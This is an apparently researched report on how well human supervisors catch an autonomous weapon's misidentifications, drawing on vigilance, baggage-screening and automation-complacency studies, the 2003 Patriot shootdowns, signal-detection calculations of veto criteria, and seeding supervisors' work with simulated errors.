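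Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested people on systems with reliability closer to that of real equipment. In two studies, people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. Bailey and Scerbo also tested whether people would detect a single automation failure over three sessions. As reliability rose, people trusted the system more and monitored it less well, and at realistic levels they monitored it very poorly. They also did worse when the displays were harder to interpret.

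People also monitored the system less well the longer they had worked with it. An armed force that tests its supervisors in their first week could therefore overestimate how well they will perform after a year. Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, appears to describe the same two studies. Bailey also found that people who reported more trust and confidence in automation monitored it less well overall. Singh, Tiwari and Singh tested 120 non-pilots in a flight simulation and found more complacency when the automation's reliability was high and constant.

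These experiments support the worry that people catch a smaller share of a machine's failures when the machine is reliable, but they do not separate the effect of failures being rare from the effect of people trusting the machine. They also concern a particular kind of failure. In the 1992 simulator, the computer failed by doing nothing, and a green "OK" light stayed on while a pointer drifted, so participants had to notice the problem without any prompt. A supervisor who must approve each engagement receives a prompt every time, which should lower misses, but when the machine has misidentified a target, the prompt contains that wrong answer.

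### Soldiers and officer cadets

In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* (2017), Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson had 28 soldiers detect simulated people in a virtual environment and decide whether they were hostile or friendly. The soldiers did this by day and by night, with and without a system that marked possible targets. The system helped them detect people, especially at night. They were also better at telling hostile from friendly among figures the system had marked.

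The experimenters also varied whether the system tended to mark hostile figures, friendly ones, or neither. When a system favours hostile figures, a smaller share of the figures it marks are friendly, much as misidentifications become rarer when a weapon improves. The soldiers' decision criterion for marked figures shifted with the system's bias, but by less than the odds justified, a pattern psychologists call "sluggish beta". This suggests that soldiers, like other people, let the mix of figures a machine selects influence what they see in each one. The sluggishness is mildly reassuring, because soldiers who adjusted fully would have accepted even more of the system's mistakes. Reiner and colleagues did not test errors as rare as one in 1,000.

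*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a larger experiment on whether future officers follow a machine's wrong advice. It compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice rounds, they classified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

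In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. These rates are low partly because the AI's advice was correct in many of the trials. For trials with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues' statistical model gives rates of 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). Even these rates may understate how readily people defer to wrong advice because, judging by the number of trials, they seem to include cases in which the advice matched the person's first answer and there was nothing to change.

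The same problem affects a less flattering finding by Kahn and colleagues, that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. Participants who had already identified the aircraft correctly had no reason to switch when the AI agreed, but they seem to be counted as having rejected its advice. The comparison between cadets and public is more useful than either percentage, although it also has weaknesses. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and only 236 of the 529 cadets invited completed it. The cadets also did better in practice, with 77% correct against the public's 52%, but the difference in following wrong advice remained after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores.

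None of this tests how people respond to rare errors. Four of the eight kinds of advice were wrong, so participants had ample opportunity to learn that the advice was poor. They also committed to an answer before seeing the advice. A supervisor of a reliable weapon sees the machine's answer first, and that answer is almost never wrong. Kahn and colleagues note that they tested only one form of overreliance, acting on wrong advice. They could not test whether people fail to act when a system gives no warning, as people did in the flight simulator.

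Cadets also changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues regard this as good calibration, and it is sensible to give more weight to a better-tested adviser. But it also means that a weapon's good test results will make well-trained officers less inclined to dispute its identifications, including the few that are wrong.

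### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The Patriot classifies the objects its radar detects, and in automatic mode it can fire at them unless an operator intervenes.

On 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew could not see the aircraft, only a symbol on their screen for a missile coming straight at them. The system sent the radio query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically but got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in what they took to be self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

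A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, identified several causes. The Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered types from all over the world rather than only those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's flight path fitted these criteria as it descended towards its base. The aircraft's equipment for answering the radio query had probably failed. The battery's full communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the air traffic around them. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and had not taught them enough about identifying false alarms.

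On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot. This time the system had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that a commander ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not intend to fire yet. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once a launcher was ready. If that account is right, the supervisors had not approved the attack, and being better at detecting errors would have helped only if they had caught this one before the order.

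In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It criticised the poor identification equipment and the lack of a shared air picture. It also found that operators had learned to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks. They were instead fighting a war with few missiles and many friendly aircraft, in which the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. When aircraft so outnumber missiles, a system that mistakes even a tiny fraction of aircraft for missiles will produce many false targets relative to real ones.

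This makes the Patriot cases poor evidence for the low-prevalence effect. The system engaged nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so it was wrong in 2 of 11 engagements, or 18%, which is far above 0.1%. The true share is uncertain because it should also include any false targets that crews declined to shoot at. Individual crews saw only a small part of the war and had not been trained to expect many errors, so they may well have believed that errors were rare, and that belief could have contributed to the mistaken engagements. But even a crew that suspected an error would have had trouble confirming it from a symbol, a flight path and an unanswered radio query. In signal detection terms, the limited information on the screen kept their sensitivity low. A more lenient criterion for vetoing would have spared the Tornado but also raised the risk of letting a real missile through.

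Supervisors can also make the wrong decision by rejecting a correct answer from the machine. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. A supervisor who had learned only to distrust the machine would not have prevented this error.

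### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied an autonomous weapon's error rate and measured how many of its misidentifications supervisors caught. No publicly documented case from 2025 or 2026 appears to provide this evidence either. A useful account would need to establish how often the weapon erred, what its supervisor could see, and how many errors other supervisors had stopped.

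Applying the low-prevalence effect to weapons is therefore an inference. It is plausible because people miss hazards in moving scenes more often when the hazards are rare, and monitor machines less well when the machines are reliable. The main reason for doubt is that the effect disappeared in the mammography experiments once people had prompts and several kinds of mass to find. The size of the effect for weapons is unknown.

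Experiments on industrial inspection show how researchers could study this question. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection* reanalyzes a 2026 experiment in which people monitored an automated system that inspected smartphone screens for scratches. The experimenters varied how far the system's reliability fell. The paper estimates how far reliability must fall, in a given period of monitoring, for a person to have a 50% chance of reporting a failure. A similar experiment with a simulated weapon could vary the error rate and record which individual errors people stop.

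Testing this at a realistic error rate would be laborious. If one engagement in 1,000 involved a misidentification, each participant would have to review 10,000 engagements to see ten misidentifications. At ten seconds each, that would take almost 28 hours without breaks, and ten cases are still too few to measure one person's catch rate precisely. Researchers could shorten the work by making errors more common, but then they would no longer be testing whether people catch rare errors.

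## How to estimate the share of misidentifications a supervisor will catch

At 50 engagements a day, the weapon in the example takes 200 working days to make its ten misidentifications, so watching the supervisor is a slow way to learn how many they catch. An armed force can instead calculate a catch rate in advance from how often the weapon errs, how well the supervisor can tell its errors from its correct identifications, and how serious each kind of mistake is. The result is the catch rate of a supervisor who weighs all this perfectly. Real supervisors will catch somewhat more or fewer, but the armed force needs this figure to judge whether a given catch rate is poor.

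### The weapon's error rate

The calculation starts from the prevalence of misidentifications, p. It is tempting to read p off the weapon's accuracy in tests, but p also depends on how many harmless objects the weapon meets:

p = false targets / (false targets + real targets recognised)

For the Patriot in 2003, Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* puts the ratio of friendly to enemy objects in the sky at 4,000 to 1. Suppose a system recognised all nine ballistic missiles and mistook one in 10,000 of the 41,000 aircraft sorties for a missile. It would produce about four false targets alongside the nine real ones, so p would be about 31%, even though the system identified 99.99% of the aircraft correctly.

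Test accuracy also holds only under conditions like those of the test. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a modern image-recognition network on radar pictures of vehicles. It scored 99.1% on MSTAR, a widely used set of ten military vehicles. On a newer set of 40 civilian vehicle models, it scored 96.8% on pictures from the scenes it had trained on and 22.8% on pictures from new scenes. The network had partly learned to recognise the ground. When Shaya blanked out the vehicles in MSTAR and left only a thin frame of terrain, a network trained on those pictures still named the right vehicle 73.3% of the time. The drop to 22.8% is a good reason to distrust any p from a single test range, though it is weak evidence of how often a weapon would attack the wrong thing, because confusing two models of car is a much smaller mistake than confusing a car with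 a tank.

Even a good trial leaves p uncertain. If a trial finds ten errors in 10,000 independent engagements, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. A trial of 3,000 engagements without an error shows only that the rate is probably below 0.1%.

### The supervisor's sensitivity

Signal detection theory assumes that each engagement gives the supervisor some amount of evidence that the weapon is wrong. Among correct identifications, this evidence varies in a bell curve around zero. Among misidentifications, it varies in a bell curve around d′, the supervisor's sensitivity. The standard version of the theory gives both curves the same spread and is therefore called the equal-variance model. The supervisor vetoes whenever the evidence exceeds their decision criterion, k, so:

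catch rate = Φ(d′ − k)

wrong-veto rate = Φ(−k)

Φ is the inverse of z. It converts a distance in standard deviations from the mean into the share of a bell curve that lies below that point. The criterion k is the same as c in the earlier formula, but measured from the average correct identification instead of the midpoint between the two curves (k = c + d′/2).

A supervisor with a d′ of 2 and no bias toward stopping or allowing engagements catches 84% of misidentifications and wrongly stops 16% of correct engagements. If the same supervisor saw one wrong and one right identification side by side, they would pick out the wrong one 92% of the time. A supervisor with a d′ of 1 would do so 76% of the time.

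To estimate d′, testers can show the supervisor a set of engagements with many errors and apply the earlier formula for d′ to the rates of catches and wrong vetoes. The errors can be common in this test because Caruso and colleagues found that rarity mainly shifts the criterion and has little effect on sensitivity. The formula gives an infinite d′ if the supervisor catches every error or makes no wrong vetoes. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* avoids this with the log-linear rule, which adds half a case to each count of "present" answers and one case to each total. A supervisor who made no wrong vetoes in 200 correct engagements would then have an estimated wrong-veto rate of about 0.25%.

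### The cost of each mistake

*Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) calculates the value of a criterion by multiplying the value of each of the four possible outcomes by its probability and adding the results. Only two differences between the outcome values affect which criterion is best. One is how much worse it is to miss the error and let the attack on the tractor go ahead than to stop it. The other is how much worse it is to wrongly veto an attack on a real missile launcher and let it drive away than to fire at it.

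To weigh the two errors, the calculation needs only the ratio of the harm from attacking the wrong target to the harm from letting a real enemy escape. A ratio of 100 to 1 means that commanders would give up 100 shots at real enemies to prevent one attack on the wrong target. Experiments can't determine this ratio because it depends on who is likely to be hit, what the enemy will do if it escapes, and how much weight commanders give to each.

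### The best criterion

Before looking at the picture, the supervisor should put the odds that the weapon is wrong at p to 1 − p. What they see then changes those odds. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often such evidence appears in misidentifications than in correct identifications, and multiplying the starting odds by it gives the odds after looking. A veto is worthwhile once these exceed the cost of a wrong veto divided by the cost of a miss. The best criterion is therefore the point at which:

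likelihood ratio = ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a wrong veto / cost of a miss)

In the equal-variance model, that point lies at:

k = d′/2 + ln(likelihood ratio)/d′

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For the weapon in the example, p is 0.001. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a wrong veto, the likelihood ratio must reach 999/100, or about 10. Its logarithm is 2.30, so a supervisor with a d′ of 2 should set k at 1 + 1.15 = 2.15. The catch rate is then Φ(−0.15), or 44%, and the wrong-veto rate is Φ(−2.15), or about 1.6%.

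The table applies the same steps to other supervisors and policies over the 10,000 engagements. The last column counts each wrong veto as 1 and each miss as 100.

| Supervisor | Errors caught, out of 10 | Wrong vetoes, out of 9,990 | Share of vetoes that are right | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | – | 1,000 |
| d′ = 2, best criterion for 100-to-1 costs | 4.4 | 157 | 2.7% | 717 |
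| d′ = 2, best criterion for equal costs | 0.07 | 0.04 | 63% | 993 |
| d′ = 2, catch rate held at 84% | 8.4 | 1,585 | 0.5% | 1,744 |
| d′ = 1, best criterion for 100-to-1 costs | 0.4 | 25 | 1.4% | 990 |
| d′ = 3, best criterion for 100-to-1 costs | 7.7 | 117 | 6.2% | 349 |

If the supervisor has a d′ of 2 and a wrong attack is 100 times as bad as a lost shot, fewer than 3% of the supervisor's vetoes are right. The share is this low because it makes sense to stop any engagement with more than about a 1% chance of being wrong, and most of those engagements would have been correct. This supervisor would stop about four correct engagements a week and catch a real error about once every nine weeks. Commanders who did not know the arithmetic might well think the supervisor incompetent and a nuisance.

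If the two mistakes cost the same, the supervisor should object only to near-certain errors, and would go about 140,000 engagements between catches.

Demanding a catch rate of 84% from this supervisor is worse than having no supervisor. It prevents four more wrong attacks than the best policy but loses more than 1,400 additional legitimate shots. It would be the best policy only if a miss were about 1,000 times as bad as a wrong veto. Some people will think a miss is that bad, at least where the likely victims are civilians, and they should then accept that the weapon will lose nearly a sixth of its legitimate shots.

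A supervisor with a d′ of 1 is barely worth employing, because they can reduce the total cost by at most 1%. Raising d′ from 2 to 3 increases catches and reduces wrong vetoes at the same time, which no change of criterion can do.

These figures are approximate. A trial of 10,000 engagements leaves enough uncertainty about p that the best catch rate at a d′ of 2 could be anywhere from 30% to 56%. The equal-variance assumption is also doubtful. *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals* notes that the two bell curves may have different spreads, and *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* uses a slope of 0.6 from earlier studies of prevalence, which implies that the evidence varies about 1.7 times as much when a target is present. For a supervisor, some misidentifications would then be obvious and others nearly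 invisible. Someone who caught 84% of errors in a test while wrongly stopping 16% of correct engagements would do better than the table shows, catching 5.7 errors for 87 wrong vetoes when a missed error counts 100 times as much as a wrong veto.

### Why a high miss rate does not prove inattention

Suppose the same supervisor, with a d′ of 2, works with weapons of different reliability and still treats a missed error as 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Under the best policy, the supervisor catches 84% of the weapon's errors if it errs once in 100 engagements, 44% if it errs once in 1,000, and only 10% if it errs once in 10,000. Even a perfectly attentive supervisor who reasoned without mistakes would therefore show a strong low-prevalence effect. The number of wrong attacks would still fall as the weapon improved, from about 16 in 10,000 engagements to 5.6 and then to 0.9.

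An investigator who learns that a supervisor let six of ten errors pass thus cannot yet tell whether the supervisor was careless. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) make the same criticism of laboratory research on vigilance. Psychologists have long treated a falling detection rate as a sign of failing attention, although detection also falls when people adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a target. False alarms usually help distinguish the two causes, because lower sensitivity tends to increase them and a stricter criterion reduces them, but many vigilance tasks produce too few false alarms to show the difference.

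The supervisor's wrong vetoes could help in the same way. Suppose a supervisor ignores every second engagement and applies the best criterion to the rest. On average, they would catch 2.2 of the ten errors and make 79 wrong vetoes. An attentive supervisor who made as many wrong vetoes would catch 3.4. But with so few errors to catch, luck could easily produce a gap that size.

Direct evidence of what the supervisor did is more useful. Brookings cites a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organisation, on the Patriot shootdown of the Navy F/A-18. According to that report, the operator approved the system's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". If so, the operator failed to pay enough attention, whatever the best criterion would have been. In the *Army of None* account, however, the system fired before the commander intended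 it to.

Real supervisors are also unlikely to find the best criterion by themselves. Lynn and colleagues note that people do not easily adapt their criterion to the payoffs in an experiment. One way to forecast what supervisors will do is to use the criterion of people who searched for rare things. Fleck and Mitroff's observers had a c of about 1.4 when tools appeared in 2% of displays. A supervisor with a d′ of 2 and that criterion would catch 3.4 errors and make 82 wrong vetoes. If missing an error is 100 times as bad as a wrong veto, the best value of c is 1.15, so this supervisor would be a little too strict. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the best value is zero, and the same supervisor would be far too strict. This forecast is only a rough guess, because the criterion comes from an easier task with more common targets.

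### Missile defence and strikes that can wait

In missile defence, a wrong veto may kill a ship's crew, so it may be as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft, or worse. If the two errors are equally bad and the weapon's error rate is 0.1%, a supervisor with a d′ of 2 should let more than 99% of misidentifications pass. Vetoing more readily would cause more deaths than it prevented, though people may find this hard to accept after a friendly-fire incident.

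However, this conclusion depends heavily on the error rate. If p is 31%, as in the hypothetical Patriot calculation, the same supervisor with the same equal costs should catch 73% of the errors. A crew that wrongly believed errors were rare would therefore have set far too strict a criterion for vetoing, even if it was attentive.

According to Brookings, the US Army's manual now allows Patriot crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which a person decides whether to fire, "to reduce the risk of fratricide". Against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, crews may use automatic mode and typically do. This fits the arithmetic fairly well for ballistic missiles, because they leave less time and few friendly objects fly like them. It is less reassuring for anti-radiation missiles, because the system mistook the British Tornado for one.

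Some strikes can wait. If the supposed missile launcher is parked in a field and the drone can circle for another ten minutes, a wrong veto does little more than delay the strike by those ten minutes. Larry Lewis, who wrote the 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report, recommends "tactical patience": the force moves an unmanned platform closer to check whether there is a threat, and accepts that it may lose the machine. If a miss is then 1,000 times as bad as a wrong veto, the supervisor with a d′ of 2 should catch 84% of the errors instead of 44%. The closer look may also make errors easier to recognise. If it raises d′ to 3, the best catch rate is 93%, with about 670 wrong vetoes, most of which only delay the shot.

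The harm from an error may also vary among the engagements of a single weapon. Suppose half of its misidentifications would do 10 times as much harm as a wrong veto, and the other half 190 times as much. A supervisor who can tell the two kinds apart should use a different criterion for each, but otherwise should use the average ratio of 100, which gives the same 44% catch rate as before. Averaging the two criteria instead would be a mistake, because it would lower the catch rate to 29%. Lynn and colleagues point out the general problem that equal increases and decreases in harm do not move the best criterion by equal amounts.

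### When the weapon and the supervisor find the same cases hard

The calculation needs the supervisor's sensitivity to the weapon's own errors, which may be harder to recognise than the examples in a test.

Writers on safety often ignore the correlation between human and AI errors. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, considers a person who spots 80% of hazards in a laboratory and an AI system that spots 70%, and multiplies their failure rates to conclude that both would miss only 6%. That is correct if the two fail independently, but if they tend to miss the same hazards, the figure could be as high as 20%. Radpour does acknowledge that correlated errors are the most dangerous case, for instance when people defer to a wrong answer from the AI.

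There are good reasons to expect some correlation between a weapon's errors and its supervisor's. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites Knight and Leveson's finding that software teams who worked separately still made correlated mistakes, which Eckhardt and Lee explained by inputs that are hard for everyone. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that in breast screening, lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI. A vehicle half hidden by trees in thick haze would probably be hard for both a weapon and its supervisor to identify.

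Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured the overlap between human errors and those of Sonnet, one of Anthropic's AI models. They used 3,957 questions, such as whether a statement was true or an AI agent's plan was unsafe. For each question, they took the most common answer from a committee of three people, drawn from 416 participants. The committees were right on 62.5% of all questions, but on only 36.7% of those Sonnet got wrong. The paper's figures imply that the committees were right on about 76% of the questions Sonnet got right.

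People's errors overlapped more with the model's when they had its help. When they saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons for each, they were right on only 20.6% of the questions that it had got wrong on its own. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, so the loss doesn't show in the average. Shi and colleagues caution that they did not design the comparison to establish cause and effect. They also used text questions rather than target imagery, and chose ones that AI models often got wrong. Still, a supervisor who sees the weapon's label before judging the picture is in a rather similar position to the people who received help.

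The overlap between human and machine errors is far from complete. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and AI models judged whether images were synthetic. Across 999 images, the correlation between people's correctness and a model's was only 0.26 to 0.34, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 between models. One possible reason, given in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (2026), is that poor lighting and awkward angles cause many human errors, while machines also make mistakes that a person rarely would, such as taking two different people for the same individual. Shaya's network, which relied on the ground around a vehicle, may be another example.

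Whether overlap ruins supervision therefore depends on the weapon. In the example, suppose testers measured a d′ of 2 on ordinary mistakes, but the supervisor's d′ for the weapon's own errors is only 1. If the supervisor keeps the criterion that was best for a d′ of 2, they will catch 1.2 errors instead of 4.4 and still make 157 wrong vetoes. The total cost will be 1,032, slightly more than if they had approved everything. Testers can avoid overestimating d′ by measuring it on the weapon's own errors, if they have enough of them.

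### Errors that come in clusters

The calculation so far spreads the ten misidentifications evenly over 10,000 engagements, but real errors are likely to cluster when conditions change. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (*Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026) tested an off-the-shelf image classifier on military vehicles in three videos from Ukraine. Its accuracy was 81% and 88% on two of them but 45% on the other, a difference they link to video quality. They had not trained the classifier for the task, so a fielded system should do better, but its accuracy may well vary in the same way.

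A change in the angle of view can have a similar effect. Shaya found that accuracy averaged 57% when the radar looked down at an angle 15 degrees away from the nearest one in training, and 26% when the gap was 45 degrees. Adding pictures from the new angle for most vehicle types lowered accuracy on the types left out. At the 45-degree gap, it fell from 22.4% to 9.0%, mostly because the network misidentified them as types it had seen from that angle. By the same mechanism, an armed force that hurriedly updated its weapon with pictures of enemy vehicles might make the weapon more likely to mistake other vehicles for enemy ones.

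Suppose that all ten misidentifications in the example occur in 100 engagements after a snowfall. The error rate over the whole period is still 0.1%, but in the snow it is 10%. A supervisor who knew this would veto very readily during those 100 engagements and could approve everything else. With a d′ of 2, and a wrong attack counted as 100 times as bad as a wrong veto, they would catch 9.9 of the ten errors and make only 52 wrong vetoes. A supervisor who used the overall error rate throughout would catch 4.4 errors and make about 157 wrong vetoes. Switching the weapon off until the snow melted would be nearly as good as knowing when to veto, since it would prevent all ten wrong attacks but also 90 correct ones.

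The change is hard to notice in time. In this simplified case, a single confirmed error would show that the weapon had become unreliable, but a supervisor who still relied on the old error rate would have about an 18% chance of letting the first three errors pass. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, warns that an autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and that the same fault could affect every weapon of its type at once. If each of ten supervisors then saw a single odd identification, none would have much reason to suspect a pattern unless someone compared their reports.

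## How to seed a supervisor's work with known errors

The supervisor in the example encounters a misidentification about once every 20 working days. An armed force can add simulated misidentifications to the supervisor's work that look like any other engagement on the screen. For example, a seeded error might show a school bus labelled "troop carrier", with no real bus in danger whichever button the supervisor presses. Seeding raises experienced prevalence, the error rate that the supervisor encounters, while the weapon's own error rate stays at 0.1%.

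### Artificial signals for people on watch

Decades before the baggage-screening experiment of 2005, vigilance researchers added "artificial signals" to monitoring tasks in which real signals were scarce. Reece (1973) reviewed their experiments in *Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks* and concluded that artificial signals generally help people detect the real ones.

Wilkinson's 1964 experiment is the most informative of these. People listened to tone pulses against white noise for an hour a day and had to tell pulses of 0.5 seconds from pulses of 0.37 seconds. They did this for three days without artificial signals and for two days with 40 of them per session. Some people heard artificial signals identical to the real ones and received full, partial or no feedback. Others heard artificial signals of 0.66 seconds and received full feedback. Both artificial signals and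 feedback improved detection of the real signals, and the artificial signals that differed from the real ones helped most. People also raised more false alarms, so at least part of the gain came from their being more willing to report a signal.

Reece ran a similar experiment with a visual task. She kept the share of real signals constant and increased the share of artificial ones as the session went on. The usual decline in detection over a session disappeared, as it did when she increased the share of real signals instead.

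Other attempts went less well. Baker and O'Hanlon (1968) used a second display beside the main one as their artificial signal, and average detection did not differ reliably between their groups. Reece suspected that the signal was too unusual and too infrequent, appearing about once every half hour. Budin (1965) found that a few artificial signals kept performance steady but a large number made its decline worse.

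The closest military precedent is sonar, where operators watch for weak or brief signals that seldom come and usually get no feedback. Mackie, Wylie and Smith (1994), in *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding using signal injection*, injected signals into the display and told people how they had done. In four experiments, people detected targets markedly sooner, and the advantage generally grew with time on watch. They also looked at the display more and reported targets on less evidence. False alarms rose modestly, but people quickly recognised and reported most of these errors. A fifth experiment confirmed the benefits with trained sonar operators and prototype displays of an advanced system.

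Faster detection would help a supervisor, because a misidentification noticed after the shot counts as missed. But a wrong veto is harder to reverse than a false sonar alarm. A supervisor who stops a shot at an incoming missile and changes their mind five seconds later may have no time left to fire.

### Fictitious threats in airport X-rays

Airports routinely seed the work of their baggage screeners. Many countries require a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a traveller's bag. A screener who spots the threat learns at once that it was fictitious, according to Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Managers use the results to monitor individual screeners, and anyone whose monthly performance drops below a set standard must take remedial training.

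Becker and colleagues cite a study by Catchpole and others in which threat detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that did not. Screeners also said the system made their work more engaging. But an airport that adopts the system may improve its training or equipment at the same time, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much the fictitious threats contributed. Outsiders have little other evidence because the performance data are classified.

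Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, mention one published study of screeners at work in which fictitious threats appeared at a prevalence of 4%. They point out that screeners also look for other prohibited items, such as liquids, so they find something more often than laboratory experiments assume. A weapon's supervisor has no similar secondary targets to keep them in practice.

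### Seeds change where people look

Becker and colleagues ran four experiments with undergraduates to find out whether such seeds directly improve detection of rare targets and, if so, why.

In the first, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, in displays of 12 items. Each student searched one block of 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T, and one block with the same mix plus 50 extra displays. After each extra display, the students saw for three seconds whether it had contained a T, with any T circled in red. For about half of the students, the extra displays came in a single batch and half of them contained a T. Trainers could also use this method to retrain supervisors. For the others, Becker and colleagues scattered the extra displays among the real ones, and every extra display contained a T. In the block with extra displays, students found more of the real Ts and searched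 longer before they answered "absent", for 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76. The two methods worked about equally well, and false alarms stayed below 2.2% throughout.

The second experiment tested whether seeds help people find targets that look different from the seeds. 160 students searched for two letters at once, a T among Ls and an O among Qs, and each letter appeared in 10% of the real displays. When all 50 seeds contained the same letter, students found more real examples of that letter but no more of the other. When a letter appeared in only a fifth of the seeds, they found slightly more of it, though the result was borderline. They again searched longer before giving up, but the extra time didn't help them find a letter that never appeared in the seeds.

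The third experiment used eye-tracking to explain this. Thirty-two students searched displays of 24 items, with one letter in 80% of the seeds and the other in 20%. They found 75.6% of the real targets, compared with 68.0% without seeds. For about the first 12 fixations, they favoured items that resembled the commonly seeded letter. They inspected about as many items before answering "absent" as they did without seeds (16.8 on average, against 16.5). The share of targets they never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, but the share they looked at and failed to recognise did not change reliably.

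This finding limits what seeds can do for a supervisor. The weapon has already marked the object, so directing the supervisor's attention better helps only when they would otherwise overlook a revealing detail, such as the plough behind a supposed missile launcher. A supervisor might also look straight at the plough and explain it away, and seeds did not reduce that kind of error in this experiment.

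In the fourth experiment, 81 students searched with seeds as before, but about half of them got no feedback and so could not tell a seed from a real display. Across both groups, detection rose from 68.7% without seeds to 74.4% with them, and the gain did not differ reliably between the groups. Becker and colleagues conclude that seeds work mainly by making targets seem more common, and that feedback is useful but not essential. The experiment was probably too small to rule out a moderate effect of feedback on the gain. The feedback group detected more targets overall, at 75.1% against 68.0%, but these averages include the block without seeds, in which nobody got feedback, so the two groups may have differed in skill from the start.

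Even with seeds, the students in the third and fourth experiments missed about a quarter of the targets. Seeding raised the share they caught by six to eight percentage points, which would mean less than one extra catch for a supervisor with ten misidentifications in 10,000 engagements.

### Seeds also make people object more often

A supervisor mostly judges one marked object, which is closer to the task in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) than to a search for letters. The paper reports a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, a platform on which people compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. Users judged whether the white blood cell in each image was a "blast", a cancerous cell.

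Two-thirds of the images stood for the real work. Blasts made up 20% of these, and users got no feedback on them. The remaining third were known images with feedback. Blasts made up 20% of the known images for one group of users and 50% for another, so the first group saw blasts in 20% of all their images and the second in 30%. Individual users in the first group missed roughly 35–40% of the blasts in the real work and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the other cells. Users in the second group missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, which brought the two error rates much closer together.

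The prizes may explain part of this shift. Only the known images counted towards a user's score, and users could not tell which these were until they had answered. If half of the known images were blasts, the best way to win was to judge every image as if it had an even chance of being a blast. An armed force that grades its supervisors on seeded errors would give them the same incentive, whatever it told them about the weapon's error rate.

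Epping and colleagues also used the known images to correct people's answers afterwards. Some users had given a probability instead of a yes or no. For each of these users, Epping and colleagues fitted two numbers, α and β, to the answers on known images and then adjusted all the user's answers:

adjusted log-odds = α × stated log-odds + β

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). The adjustment backfired among individuals who saw 20% blasts in both kinds of image, and their misses rose to nearly 60%. One likely reason is that an answer counted as "blast" only if the probability was above 50%, and a realistic estimate for a rare, ambiguous cell is seldom that high. The adjustment might work better for a supervisor who considers a wrong attack 100 times as bad as a lost shot, because they should veto an attack once the probability that it is wrong reaches about 1%. Averaging nine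 people's adjusted answers and adjusting the average again cut misses to about 9%, compared with 28% for a simple vote, but few weapons will have nine supervisors.

In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) hoped that seeds could replace the second radiologist who reads each mammogram in Victoria, Australia. They ran two laboratory experiments with 34 people each, mostly undergraduates. Targets appeared in 4% of the real images. In the seeded condition, one person instead of two viewed each real image, and seeds raised the share of images with targets to 44%. Other people reviewed the images in which someone had reported a target.

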